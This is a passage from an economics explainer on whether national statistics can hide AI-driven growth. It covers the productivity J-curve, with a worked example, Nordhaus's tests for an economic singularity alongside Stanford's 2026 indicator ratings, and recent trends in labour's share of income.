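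Bontadini and colleagues describe another gap. Statisticians record an investment when a hospital buys a server, but a running cost when it rents the same computing power from a cloud company. The income from the rented equipment then appears in the software industry, although the hospital is using it. AI's earnings can therefore look more concentrated in technology than its use is.

The economist William Nordhaus pointed out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that measurement errors matter only for what final users buy. If statisticians underestimate the AI that a car maker rents, the factory still makes more cars from the same recorded inputs, so the gain appears as higher productivity in car making. Nordhaus looked for such gains outside information technology in data up to 2014 and found no broad rise. The statistics can entirely miss a free chatbot that people use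 at home, but they should include much of what firms gain from AI.

### The productivity J-curve

Spending on reorganisation is harder to see because most of it is not recorded as investment, even when the new procedures stay useful for years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson showed in *The productivity J-curve* (2021) that, as a result, recorded productivity first falls below its true path and later rises faster than true productivity.

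In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. For three years, five of them stop making goods and redesign everyone's work. Each year's redesign, which we can value at 5 units, adds 1 unit of goods to every later year's output.

| Year | Goods (recorded) | Redesign (unrecorded) | Total output | Recorded TFP growth | Actual TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
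| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 | −5.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 96 | 5 | 101 | +1.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 97 | 5 | 102 | +1.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 103 | 0 | 103 | +6.2% | 0 |

Measured productivity falls in the first year, although the workers produce as much as before. In the fourth year it rises 6.2 percent. Five of the six extra units come from workers returning to their old jobs, and the sixth is the return on the previous year's redesign. Actual TFP growth is zero throughout because the extra goods come from a larger stock of capital. People end up with 3 percent more goods, far less than someone extrapolating from the fourth year would expect.

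Brynjolfsson thinks the United States entered the later, "harvest" phase of the J-curve in 2025. This is hard to test because the J-curve fits almost any productivity figures. Weak productivity could mean that firms are making investments we can't see, and strong productivity could mean that those investments are paying off. We would need separate evidence of how much time and money firms spend on reorganising.

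US GDP is about $31 trillion, so to hide one percentage point of growth for a year, unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion. If that took 1 percent of working time, it would be 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, which is quite possible.

The J-curve could hide the early stages of a large change, or a modest gain for several years, but not growth of 12 percent a year for long. If the economy really grew at that rate while the statistics showed 2 percent, about a quarter of output would be missing from the statistics after three years. For reorganisation to explain the gap, people would have to spend ten hours of every 40-hour week on it. Free services couldn't easily explain it either, since a country that rich would presumably also want more housing, travel and medical care, which the statistics do count.

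### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed a way to recognise an approaching explosion before growth itself becomes extreme. Nordhaus used the word "singularity" for growth above 20 percent a year and derived the tests from a standard equation:

growth of output = capital's share × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour.

Capital here is measured by how much machines can do, so it grows when computers improve as well as when their number increases. If capital grows by 10 percent a year and the number of workers stays constant, output grows by 4 percent when capital's share of income is 40 percent, and by 8 percent when the share is 80 percent. Faster output growth allows more investment in machines, which makes capital grow faster too. Capital's share rises as capital grows relative to labor only if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one. In Nordhaus's simulation,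 with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10 percent a year, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share reaches about 80 percent.

Economists at Stanford, including Brynjolfsson, now track 12 indicators of this kind, some taken from Nordhaus. The right-hand column gives their ratings as of July 1, 2026, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

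| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result, with data to about 2015 | Stanford's rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Unclear, probably near one | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | No | Neutral |
| Rising share of income for capital | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No | Left out, because the ratio might fall instead |
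| Computers and software a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Unrecorded productivity gains | No | Left out for lack of regular data |

Overall, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rates six of its indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker than they sound. The lab compares recent data with what it would expect if each earlier trend had stopped in 2010. Both shares had been climbing for decades, so they got strong ratings just by continuing to climb.

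Nordhaus projected that capital's share, rising 0.47 percentage points a year, would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. In the third quarter of 2026, labour's share of business output was 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving 47 percent for everything else. At the same pace, that remainder would reach 80 percent in about 70 years, close to Nordhaus's date. Capital's share is therefore roughly in line with a slow trend that predates generative AI.

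The record low in labour's share may exaggerate the change. BLS counts customs duties as part of output, though neither workers nor owners receive them, and duties have surged, according to Haver Analytics. Suppose firms pay 55 in wages and 5 in duties, and keep 40. If duties rise to 8 and prices go up to cover them, labour's share falls from 55 to 53.4 percent, even though owners receive no more than before. Haver Analytics adjusted for such taxes, using data up to early 2026, and concluded that AI had not yet caused the expected fall in labour's share.

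In Nordhaus's simulation, wages rise ever faster even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, because total output grows so quickly. By comparison, US hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026.
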